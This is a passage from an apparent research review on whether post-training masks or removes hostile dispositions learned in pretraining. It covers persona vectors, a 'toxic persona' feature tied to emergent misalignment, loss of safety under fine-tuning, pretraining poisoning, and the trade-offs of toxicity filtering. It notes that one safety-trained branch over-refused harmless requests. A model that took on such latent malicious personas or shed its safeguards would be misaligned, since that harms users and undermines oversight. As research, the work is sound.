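- DPO reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and accounted for most of the suppression overall.
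- Reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further.

This seems to conflict with the questionnaire study of Llama 2, in which SFT sharply lowered antisocial traits and DPO changed almost nothing. But the questionnaire measured how a model answers without steering, while the Olmo study measured how well a model resists steering. The two models were also trained on different preference data. The impolite vector is probably the most relevant of the four to hostile discourse, and its result agrees with the questionnaire study that SFT matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the result to the polite tone of the example conversations.

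The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest published version, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had persona vectors. Most of the other results were similar, though post-training generally suppressed the traits less. The exception was evil. Evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The evidence that an early evil vector still works after post-training therefore comes from only one model.

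The model also has more than one direction for evil. The researchers extracted the vector from dialogues and from short stories as well, and the three versions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another. Each could still steer the model in the other two formats. So the disappearance of one direction after post-training would not show that the trait had gone.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona vectors originate in pretraining. This is hard to dispute, since they found the vectors in models that had only been pretrained. They also suggest intervening early in pretraining, for instance by filtering data, but their experiment supports this less because they never varied the data. Thirteen billion tokens of web text contain crime reports, sermons and novels as well as insults, and any of these could teach a model what malice is.

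### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* links an internal direction to unprompted bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared its sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each. Ten features strongly affected misalignment, and the researchers named the strongest the "toxic persona".

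Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comic villain. Its answer to a question about having one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature suppressed their misbehaviour. The increase in the feature's activation during fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

Sometimes the feature changed before the behaviour did. With only 5% incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data, the feature was clearly more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers. These appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. When the researchers repaired a model they had trained on insecure code by training it on correct health advice, misaligned answers almost disappeared, but the feature remained more active than in the original GPT-4o. This is close to what "masked" means,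 and the original GPT-4o is a proper comparison because it never had the harmful fine-tuning. But the model was exposed to bad advice from an assistant late in training, not to hostile text in pretraining.

The autoencoder was built on the base model's activity, so the feature does come from pretraining. To interpret it, the researchers searched an open collection of web text for the passages that activated it most, which were mostly quotations from morally questionable people. In one, two wartime airmen joke about firing at mansions. Another comes from a news article about an annual prize for sexist remarks, which quotes the remarks to mock them. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and one to scathing reviews. Much of this text is reporting, history and fiction that contains hostile speech, and a corpus with no abusive forum posts would still include plenty of it.

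Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked more systematically for the texts behind such features, using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, steering with one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

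They then ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic blog posts about politics. Again, some of these documents are hostile, and others describe hostility or were written by people who suffered it.

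If such documents are enough to create a harmful persona, fine-tuning on them might bring it out. Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 of them for each of three features, lightly edited them, and presented them as answers to user questions. Fewer than 5% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and the models often became incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. New pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so both the content and the form of the training data contributed. The researchers suggest that the synthetic answers attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, instead of teaching a new one.

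Although the human-written documents failed, the same kind of text may still have built the feature during pretraining. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning an assistant are a poor imitation of that process. The researchers say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or midtraining, but they could not afford it.

### Why a surviving representation is not yet a disposition

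A model needs some representation of cruelty to recognise it. The probe in GPT-2 identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. Moderation requires this ability, and an assistant must be able to tell abuse from banter before it can refuse to write abuse. Directions representing toxicity and malice are therefore likely to survive good post-training, whether or not the model is inclined to be toxic or malicious.

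Steering is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the model can use the direction when generating text as well as when reading it. But the researcher induces the behavior, so steering doesn't show what the model would do without intervention. Without steering, the Olmo base model scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil on neutral prompts. It had been trained on trillions of tokens of web text, could be steered along a direction for evil, and had received no post-training, yet its output was almost never evil unless something in the prompt called for it. On these prompts, there was hardly any disposition for later training to mask.

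People who worry about masking can reply that a ready-made direction makes hostility easy to bring out, and OpenAI's results support them. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction, before any fine-tuning, made it better at predicting all the incorrect-advice datasets. Training on such data can therefore reduce the model's prediction errors by strengthening a character the model already represents. Prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character also activate this direction strongly. The direction is therefore a real weakness, but it is evidence of how easily someone could make the model hostile, not of how often the model will be hostile to an ordinary user.

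It is also unclear whether hostile text creates this weakness. All the models in these studies were trained on ordinary web text, and none of the studies compared them with models trained on the same text without its hostile part. The 4chan experiment made this comparison and found toxicity slightly easier to detect inside the models trained on more 4chan text, but it probed them before post-training.

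A better experiment would separate hostile discourse from writing about hostility. Researchers would pretrain several models on a corpus containing insulting and threatening posts, and several others on the same corpus with those posts replaced by civil ones of similar length and subject. Both corpora would keep the novels, court reports and history books, so that all the models could learn what cruelty is. Researchers could check this by testing whether probes detect toxic comments equally well in both groups. After identical post-training, they would extract a hostility vector from each model separately, because separately trained models do not share coordinates. They would then measure how active the vector is during ordinary conversations, and how much steering it takes to make each model hostile.

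In a hypothetical result, the exposed models turn hostile at a steering strength of 0.2 and the others at 0.5. The hostile posts may have left a masked disposition, or they may only have made the direction clearer, as Li and colleagues believe 4chan data did. To tell which, the researchers would also have to steer both groups away from hostility, starting from prompts that provoke it. If the direction is only clearer, the exposed models should be easier to steer both ways, whereas a masked disposition should make them easier to push towards hostility and harder to pull back. The vector should then also be more active in them on neutral prompts, such as a request for a recipe.

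## Further training as a test of whether a disposition was removed

If post-training only masks a disposition, further training on something unrelated may bring it back. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports the effects of one pass of training on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset that Xing and colleagues later used in their repair attempts, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models had already had extensive safety training, but their rates of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data limited GPT-3.5's rate to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 did no better.

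Post-training may have only hidden a willingness to help with anything, or the fine-tuning could have taught compliance anew, since nearly every Alpaca example shows an assistant following instructions. The experiment did not compare models with different pretraining, and it measured help with dangerous requests, not hostility towards the user.

### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation called elasticity, the tendency of further training to return a post-trained model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. The argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it by giving likely continuations short codes. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. This is the usual training loss in different units, so reducing the loss is equivalent to shortening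 the compressed text.

Ji and colleagues then treat pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning as a joint attempt to compress several datasets. They picture each dataset as a branching tree of possible token sequences, with a probability at every fork. A model of limited size can store only the upper part of the tree. For a mixture of datasets, the probability at each fork is an average weighted by the size of each dataset, so the largest one dominates. Their central relation is

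|D_i| × ΔKL_i ≈ the same value for every dataset i

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset's actual distribution, and ΔKL_i is how much this distance changes when later training disturbs the model. The researchers compare the datasets to springs joined end to end: under the same pull, a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one.

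Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model was trained on a trillion tokens in pretraining and a billion in post-training. A disturbance that moved it 0.001 units from the pretraining data would move it one unit from the post-training data. The model could therefore lose the politeness it learned in post-training long before its grammar got any worse.

One of the account's two predictions, "resistance", is that a pretrained model is harder to push away from its original behaviour than to push back. To test this, Ji and colleagues divided a supervised fine-tuning dataset into thirds and saved the model after each third. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B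 on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 from the last version back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. However, the last version had already trained on all the data that shaped the first version's answers, while the first had not seen the later data. Memory of that earlier data could therefore produce this result without any pull from pretraining.

"Rebound" means that the further post-training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster it returns. In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. These were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails collection in the other. Models with more positive training started better, dropped faster after the first few negative examples and ended worse. The decline then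 slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance to change near the pretrained state.

The drop was also steeper in larger models and in versions of one small model, TinyLlama, that were trained on more pretraining text. The TinyLlama result supports the theory most directly, because it varies the amount of pretraining. But the negative examples taught the opposite of the positive ones, so the experiment did not test the effect of unrelated data. The steeper drops may also partly reflect higher starting points, which left more room to fall.

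### From compression to behaviour

Ji and colleagues' derivation has a sign problem. They calculate that further training raises a "normalized compression rate" for both datasets, much faster for the smaller one, and they read a rise as worse compression. But they define this rate as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so it should rise when compression improves. Their relation is better treated as a hypothesis than as a proven law.

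The mathematics also describes a model that fits all its datasets at once. Real training goes through them in order, so once fine-tuning begins, the pretraining text can act only through what it left in the parameters. The order of the data would make no difference in a joint fit, but it made a large difference in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

Even if the relation is correct, it describes average prediction over a whole dataset. Whether an assistant refuses a request or insults a user can depend on the first few words of its reply, which barely affect that average. A model that returns to its pretrained state also does not necessarily become hostile. Olmo's base model, for example, was almost never evil on neutral prompts. Elasticity would make an assistant behave more like its base model, so hostile pretraining text would matter only as far as it had made the base model more hostile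 in ordinary situations.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the pretraining corpus at all. They split the effect of each SFT step into a "driving force" from the new examples and a "rebound force" from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

rebound = −a × C_aligned + (1 − a) × C_misaligned

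Here a is the probability that the model's answer is aligned. C measures how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are among answers of each kind. It is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and nearly always words them the same way, so that C_aligned is 0.5 and C_misaligned is 0.1. The rebound force is −0.45 + 0.01 = −0.44, a strong push away from alignment. If its aligned answers were as varied as its misaligned ones, with both values at 0.1, the force would be only −0.08. A model that gives misaligned answers 90% of the time, in equally repetitive language, has a force of +0.44, back towards alignment.

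The equation therefore predicts rebound in both directions, and the experiments found it. Huang and colleagues gave base models some basic instruction training, made them misaligned with bad examples and then trained them on good ones. The misalignment largely disappeared within a few steps. Ji and colleagues had also seen rebound when they put the negative film reviews first. So any recently acquired habit may be fragile, whether good or bad.

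Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of repetitive wording by training models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a variety of styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety. Among models that were equally safe before this further training, those that had learned from more repetitive answers lost their safety faster. This suggests that a developer who teaches civility with one stock apology would get a less durable result than one who uses varied conversations.

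Huang and colleagues' last experiment shows why behaviour alone is poor evidence of removal. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones until their safety scores had returned to roughly the starting level. When the models were trained on safe answers again, those with more of the original safety training relearned faster. Similarly, benign fine-tuning seemed to remove misalignment, but a few steps of training on bad examples brought it back. A pull towards pretraining cannot explain why models with similar scores relearn at different speeds. The earlier training must have left something behind, so relearning speed is a useful test of whether a disposition was masked rather than removed. However, the study covered only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and did not measure the two forces directly.

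There is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning moves models towards their pretrained state. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,000 harmless instruction examples by gradient size (how strongly each would change the model's parameters) and fine-tuned on 3,000 at a time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with mid-sized gradients raised it only to 5.8%. The largest-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of its base model, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

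Many of these examples asked for very short answers, which differ from an assistant's wordy style, so part of the return to the base model may be a change of format. Format also mattered in the brain rot study, where short posts caused much of the damage. Examples with large gradients moved parameters somewhat more towards the base model than examples with medium gradients did, but only in the last layer, and the correlations were modest (.18 to .41).

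### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, come closest to the comparison this test requires, because their models differ only in pretraining text. They started from a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, that had read 49 billion tokens. From it they made six branches, each of which read 500 million more tokens from a single source:

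- educational web pages
- web pages chosen by a different filter
- writing about values and how an AI should behave
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- safety text, in which critiques and revisions accompany harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers.

The safety text drew partly on RealToxicityPrompts, so some of it was probably hostile in the sense used here.

All six branches then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they looked so alike that a developer would have considered them interchangeable. The branch that had ended on educational web pages refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%, and the two differed by about a point in both general ability and following instructions.

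The researchers next applied DPO with 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness. Since these pairs did not target refusal, any loss of it was a side effect. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell, including a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token copy to SFT. Each figure is an average over three post-training runs.

| Harmful requests from | No extra text | Web text last | Safety text last |
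|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety branch started no higher in refusal than the web branch and lost about eight points less during DPO. DPO changed the parameters of both branches by about the same amount, so the safety branch had not simply learned less. The result also held with reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded the models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both learned equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. On another arithmetic task, the web branch lost 18.2 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

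It is less clear which feature of the safety text helped. The writing about values contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection, so copying refusals probably doesn't explain the benefit. But the synthetic educational text, which had nothing to do with safety, gave some protection on two of the three tests. After DPO, the overall refusal rate of the branch trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety branch's, though with three runs per branch, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

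Two further branches were trained on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first, so another 500 million tokens of web text had been enough to cancel the benefit of the safety text.

The effect also depended on how much text the model had already been trained on. Lu and colleagues trained checkpoints from later in pretraining on the same 500 million tokens. "Protection" is the web branch's loss of refusal minus the safety branch's.

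| Tokens read before the final text | Final text as a share of these | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

(The first figure is 9.1 and not 8.2 because this calculation kept test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

The middle value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. The model with 4 trillion tokens also refused over 99% of AdvBench requests after DPO, which left almost no room for a difference on that test. But a second check supports the importance of the share. Lu and colleagues started from the 49-billion-token copy again and shortened the final text. They still found a clear effect with 50 million tokens, or about 0.1%, but almost none with 5 million, or about 0.01%.

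For Olmo 3, 0.1% of pretraining would be about 6 billion tokens. Hostile posts would have to make up 6% of its 100-billion-token midtraining stage to match that. This is a larger share than one would expect in data selected for mathematics and code, though a developer who added a large forum archive at that stage could exceed it.

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On a test of such requests, its refusal rate fell by 13.5 points less than the web branch's. This gap was larger than on AdvBench or BeaverTails but smaller than on XSTest, so the safety text seems to have preserved a general habit of refusing rather than better judgement. General ability fell by 0.9 points, and the two branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier. When Lu and colleagues repeated the work with another model, Pythia-1B,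 DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch, this time without extra refusals of harmless requests.

These experiments show that late pretraining can leave a difference that ordinary tests after SFT miss, but not that raw hostile text would leave a harmful one. In the safety text, a critique followed each bad answer, and no branch was trained on hostile posts without commentary. The study also measured the loss of a good habit learned in SFT rather than the return of a bad one from pretraining. A more direct test would add a seventh branch whose pretraining ends with forum quarrels, and measure hostile replies after each training stage.

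Other work suggests that early text can matter too. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models that had or had not seen some music-related text in pretraining. After fine-tuning on a music collection, both groups did about equally well on such text. After further fine-tuning on general instructions, the models with early exposure often retained much more of that performance. Sam and colleagues found that models kept their safety best through later fine-tuning on mathematics if safety data entered pretraining after about 20% of the tokens, at least under ordinary sampling. This may be compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text helps only when it comes last, because their safety-first branch received no more safety text after its first 500 million tokens, whereas data that enters at 20% can continue to the end.

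### Opinions that later training reversed

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that one kind of later training, SFT, easily reversed a model's dispositions. They used 200 questions from American surveys on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 11 mixtures of these answers, from purely Republican to purely Democratic, and the resulting models had a wide range of opinions. At one extreme the model always sided with Republicans when it agreed with either party, and at the other it sided with Democrats 99% of the time.

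They then trained every version again on each of the 11 mixtures. After a second round of SFT, the starting point hardly mattered, and all versions became balanced when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO preserved more of the original opinion. Under DPO, balanced data left models close to where they had started. A strongly partisan model became neutral only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side.

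Some models trained with reinforcement learning could not be brought back to neutral with any mixture. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards. A model that gives the same answer every time has no differences to learn from. Liu and colleagues propose this to explain why GRPO exaggerated imbalances less than other methods, but it would also explain why GRPO struggled to change a firm opinion. Similarly, hostility might escape correction if a model is never hostile on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, because there would be nothing to penalize.

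A model may keep its old opinion even after it reverses its answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on answers from the party those models now opposed and recorded how many answers flipped. The right comparison is a model that was neutral before it acquired its final opinion, because it never favored the other party.

| First opinion, then final opinion | Flipped after two stages | Flipped after three stages |
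|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Neutral, then Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 35% | 62% |

After two stages of post-training, a model's earlier partisanship made little difference to how readily the final fine-tuning flipped its answers, so the old opinion was largely gone as far as this test can tell. After three stages, which always included both DPO and reinforcement learning, models flipped far more readily if they had once held the opposite view. Prompting would not have revealed this weakness, because telling these models to choose the other party's answer changed only about 6% of their answers. The three-stage result fits the definition of masking, but the figures come from one model and one set of questions, and the final fine-tuning taught the opposing answers directly.

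Liu and colleagues installed these opinions during post-training, using reworded versions of the test questions. A second SFT dataset in the same format can replace such answers much more directly than it can change a manner absorbed from millions of forum posts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini, Sam and colleagues as evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned in post-training. But that work concerned safety data, and nobody has repeated Liu's experiment with opinions or hostility from pretraining.

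*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that post-training changes the strength of stereotypical preferences only modestly and leaves them in largely the same parts of the network. Copying internal activity from base models into their post-trained versions, or the other way round, had about the same effect as copying it within one model. Post-training does not remove these associations from pretraining, but like the directions for toxicity and malice, they are not necessarily inclinations to act.

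### Which method, dose and timing favour removal

SFT is the most promising method when its examples directly contradict the unwanted behaviour and vary in wording and situation. Repetitive examples produce a less stable change, and unrelated ones may not change the behaviour at all. DPO can help if the two answers in each pair differ in the relevant way. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that common preference datasets barely changed the values models had acquired in SFT, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Pairs chosen to express widely different values did override those acquired in SFT. For hostility, this means pairing civil answers with contemptuous ones.

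Reinforcement learning seems the weakest method for removing a disposition, at least when its rewards concern something else. Research summarized in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* suggests that a model learning from its own answers tends to find the solution closest to the original model. This helps preserve abilities, but it would also preserve an unwanted disposition. Lu and colleagues found that rewards for arithmetic wore away some of the refusal that SFT had taught, so a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could unintentionally weaken civility.

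The effect of hostile text probably depends on its share of the training data, but even a small share can do harm. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that deliberately planted text amounting to 0.1% of pretraining data had measurable effects after SFT and DPO in three of four cases. That figure is not a threshold for ordinary hostility, because the planted text is uniform and designed to produce one particular response, while hostile posts are varied and compete with far more examples of civil writing.

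Later training is more likely to remove a hostile disposition when the hostile text comes early and much other text follows it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, 500 million tokens of web text were enough to erase the effect of an equal amount of safety text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, stories of misaligned AI placed at the end of the training data still had an effect after post-training, although they made up only about 0.1% of that data. Removal is therefore least likely if a developer adds hostile text in the final stage of base-model training, teaches civility with a few stock phrases, and then relies on reinforcement learning for technical tasks. Scattering the hostile text through early pretraining and following it with varied examples of how to answer angry people well makes removal most likely.

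## What filtering out toxic text gains and costs

Removing hostile text from the corpus before pretraining leaves less for post-training to undo. Developers need automatic filters to do this, since nobody can read billions of documents, and every such filter misses some hostile text and removes some harmless text.

### How filters work

The simplest filter is a word list, which ignores context. The Google researchers who built C4, the source of the clean text in the 4chan experiment, originally dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of mostly sexual terms. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested this list and a list of slurs on web sentences that mention a known person. The five most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's name, for the C4 list and "married to" for the slur list.

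A classifier such as Perspective scores a whole passage, and the developer drops text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hostile text but also more harmless text. Classifiers also differ in what they flag, so the choice of classifier determines what counts as harmful. In the same samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, while the Allen Institute's classifier for its Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. A third classifier, profanity-check, flagged 2,155, but these included only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

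The developer must also decide how much text to delete when the filter flags something. Many filters delete the whole document, so one abusive comment can cause the loss of a long, civil discussion. Others delete single sentences or, in recent experiments, single tokens.

Even an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless text when toxic text is rare. Suppose 1% of a million documents are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would remove 9,000 toxic documents and 49,500 harmless ones.

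| | Toxic documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 940,500 |

About 85% of the removed documents are harmless. If the developer raises the threshold so that the filter catches only 60% of the toxic documents and flags 0.5% of the others, the filter removes 4,950 harmless documents but leaves 4,000 toxic ones in the corpus.

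A second filter can reduce the number of harmless documents removed. If it checked the 58,500 documents removed by the first, had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 8,100 toxic documents and only 2,475 harmless ones. Real filters often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. *Deep Ignorance* used this method to find text related to biological weapons. A word list let about 92% of pretraining documents through without further checks, and a classifier could then review the rest. In the midtraining data, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

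### What filtering did to 1.5-billion-parameter models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on filtering, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected data. For some, they took a version of C4 without the word-list filter and removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also tried the word list itself, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

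They measured toxic output as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts was toxic. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how often it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one, where guessing would score 50. The recognition column below averages four test sets. The last column gives the change in question-answering scores relative to the unfiltered model.

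| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 90.1 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 88.9 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 88.3 | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 88.1 | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 87.5 | −1.2% |
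| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 87.3 | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 | −2.7% |
| Any listed word | 79% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 87.3 | not reported |

The strictest filter halved toxic output after non-toxic prompts, but it discarded 39% of the data. Removing only the most toxic 2% changed almost nothing. The models' toxicity therefore did not come mainly from a few extreme pages, and a developer who wants a clear reduction has to remove a lot of moderately toxic text too.

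Recognition of toxic text declined slowly until the strictest filtering threshold. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on a test set designed to be difficult for classifiers. On ToxiGen, the score fell by less than a point. All the models had been fine-tuned to recognise toxicity, but this did not make up for what the filtered model had missed in pretraining. The decline in question answering is harder to interpret, because the researchers point out that it may simply be due to having less text.

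Each version had only one training run. The unfiltered C4 model scored 91.2 on one recognition test in the first set of results and 93.1 on the same test in the second, so a difference of a point or two means little. The steady trend across thresholds is more convincing. The effect was also weaker on the Pile, a more varied corpus, where the strictest filter reduced toxic output after non-toxic prompts from 44.4 to 31.4. Perspective both selected the text to remove and scored the results, so the study may have missed any polite contempt that remained.

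Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, which keep text that resembles Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources. These filters improved question answering by up to 2.5% on average, but toxic output after non-toxic prompts rose from 41.8 to between 44 and 46. One reason may be that well-written text can still be toxic. In the Pile, books scored high for quality but were the most toxic domain. Leaving out books, which made up 7% of the data, lowered the overall measure of toxic output by 6%. Leaving out a small category of chat logs, emails, subtitles and posts from a technology forum hardly changed it.

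Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern in the data itself. Their quality filter, modelled on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter. Still, the rise in toxic output that Longpre and colleagues saw may be partly due to chance, because removing the *highest*-quality text also increased toxic output.

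Later work has made the benefit of toxicity filtering less certain. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output only in base models, and in the 4chan experiment the models trained without 4chan text lost their advantage after post-training. Longpre and colleagues had already advised developers to protect a model's ability to recognize toxic text when pretraining it, and to reduce its toxic output afterwards.

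### Whose writing the filters remove

A filter makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. In the invented corpus, suppose that 10,000 of the harmless documents are in a dialect that the filter wrongly flags 30% of the time. The filter then removes 3,000 of them instead of the 500 expected from the overall rate, and its overall accuracy barely changes.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues found a gap of this kind in C4 in 2021. The word list had removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in white American English. It had also removed harmless writing by and about gay people. The researchers recommended against filtering with such lists. By contrast, Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano wanted stronger filters after finding plenty of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl, the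 web archive that C4 draws on.

In two other studies from 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues tested several ways of making a language model less toxic, and Johannes Welbl and colleagues tested filtered pretraining data among other methods. According to Wang and colleagues, both found that detoxifying the training data marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minorities. The models became worse at predicting such text, probably because toxicity classifiers associate it with abuse. These models may serve some users less well even if they produce no insults.

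Quality filters are also biased. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reconstructed the one OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and found that it gave higher scores to a style of writing more common in wealthier American postcodes. Its scores did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

Recent audits suggest that the problem persists, though their figures need careful interpretation. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the sexual word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The Dolma classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of the women and 0.3% of mentions of the men. Part of this gap reflects the filters working as intended, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

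*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The slur list, by contrast, flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than of cisgender ones (5.7%).

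Because the sample contains only sentences that some filter had already flagged, these percentages show that sexual vocabulary is the usual reason for flagging writing about transgender people, not that filters remove three quarters of all such writing. The same caution applies to the audit's most extreme result, that the sexual word list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions. The Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from adult advertising.

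Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates the error rate for ordinary text. One sentence that the Dolma classifier flagged described how to examine a wart. The filters also missed a good deal. Of the sentences that had passed all four filters, a separate model trained to judge safety put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups.

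### What developers do

Meta said in 2023 that it had filtered Llama 2's pretraining data only lightly to keep the model useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and to avoid accidentally removing demographic groups from the data. It also expected that a model pretrained on toxic text would need fewer examples during safety training. The 4chan experiment gave some support to this expectation two years later.

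Other developers of open models have filtered more. The Allen Institute used a toxicity classifier to build Dolma, the corpus for its first Olmo models, and checked how the classifier affected text in different English dialects. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe such checks as rare. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, a multilingual model from 2025, built toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring documents.

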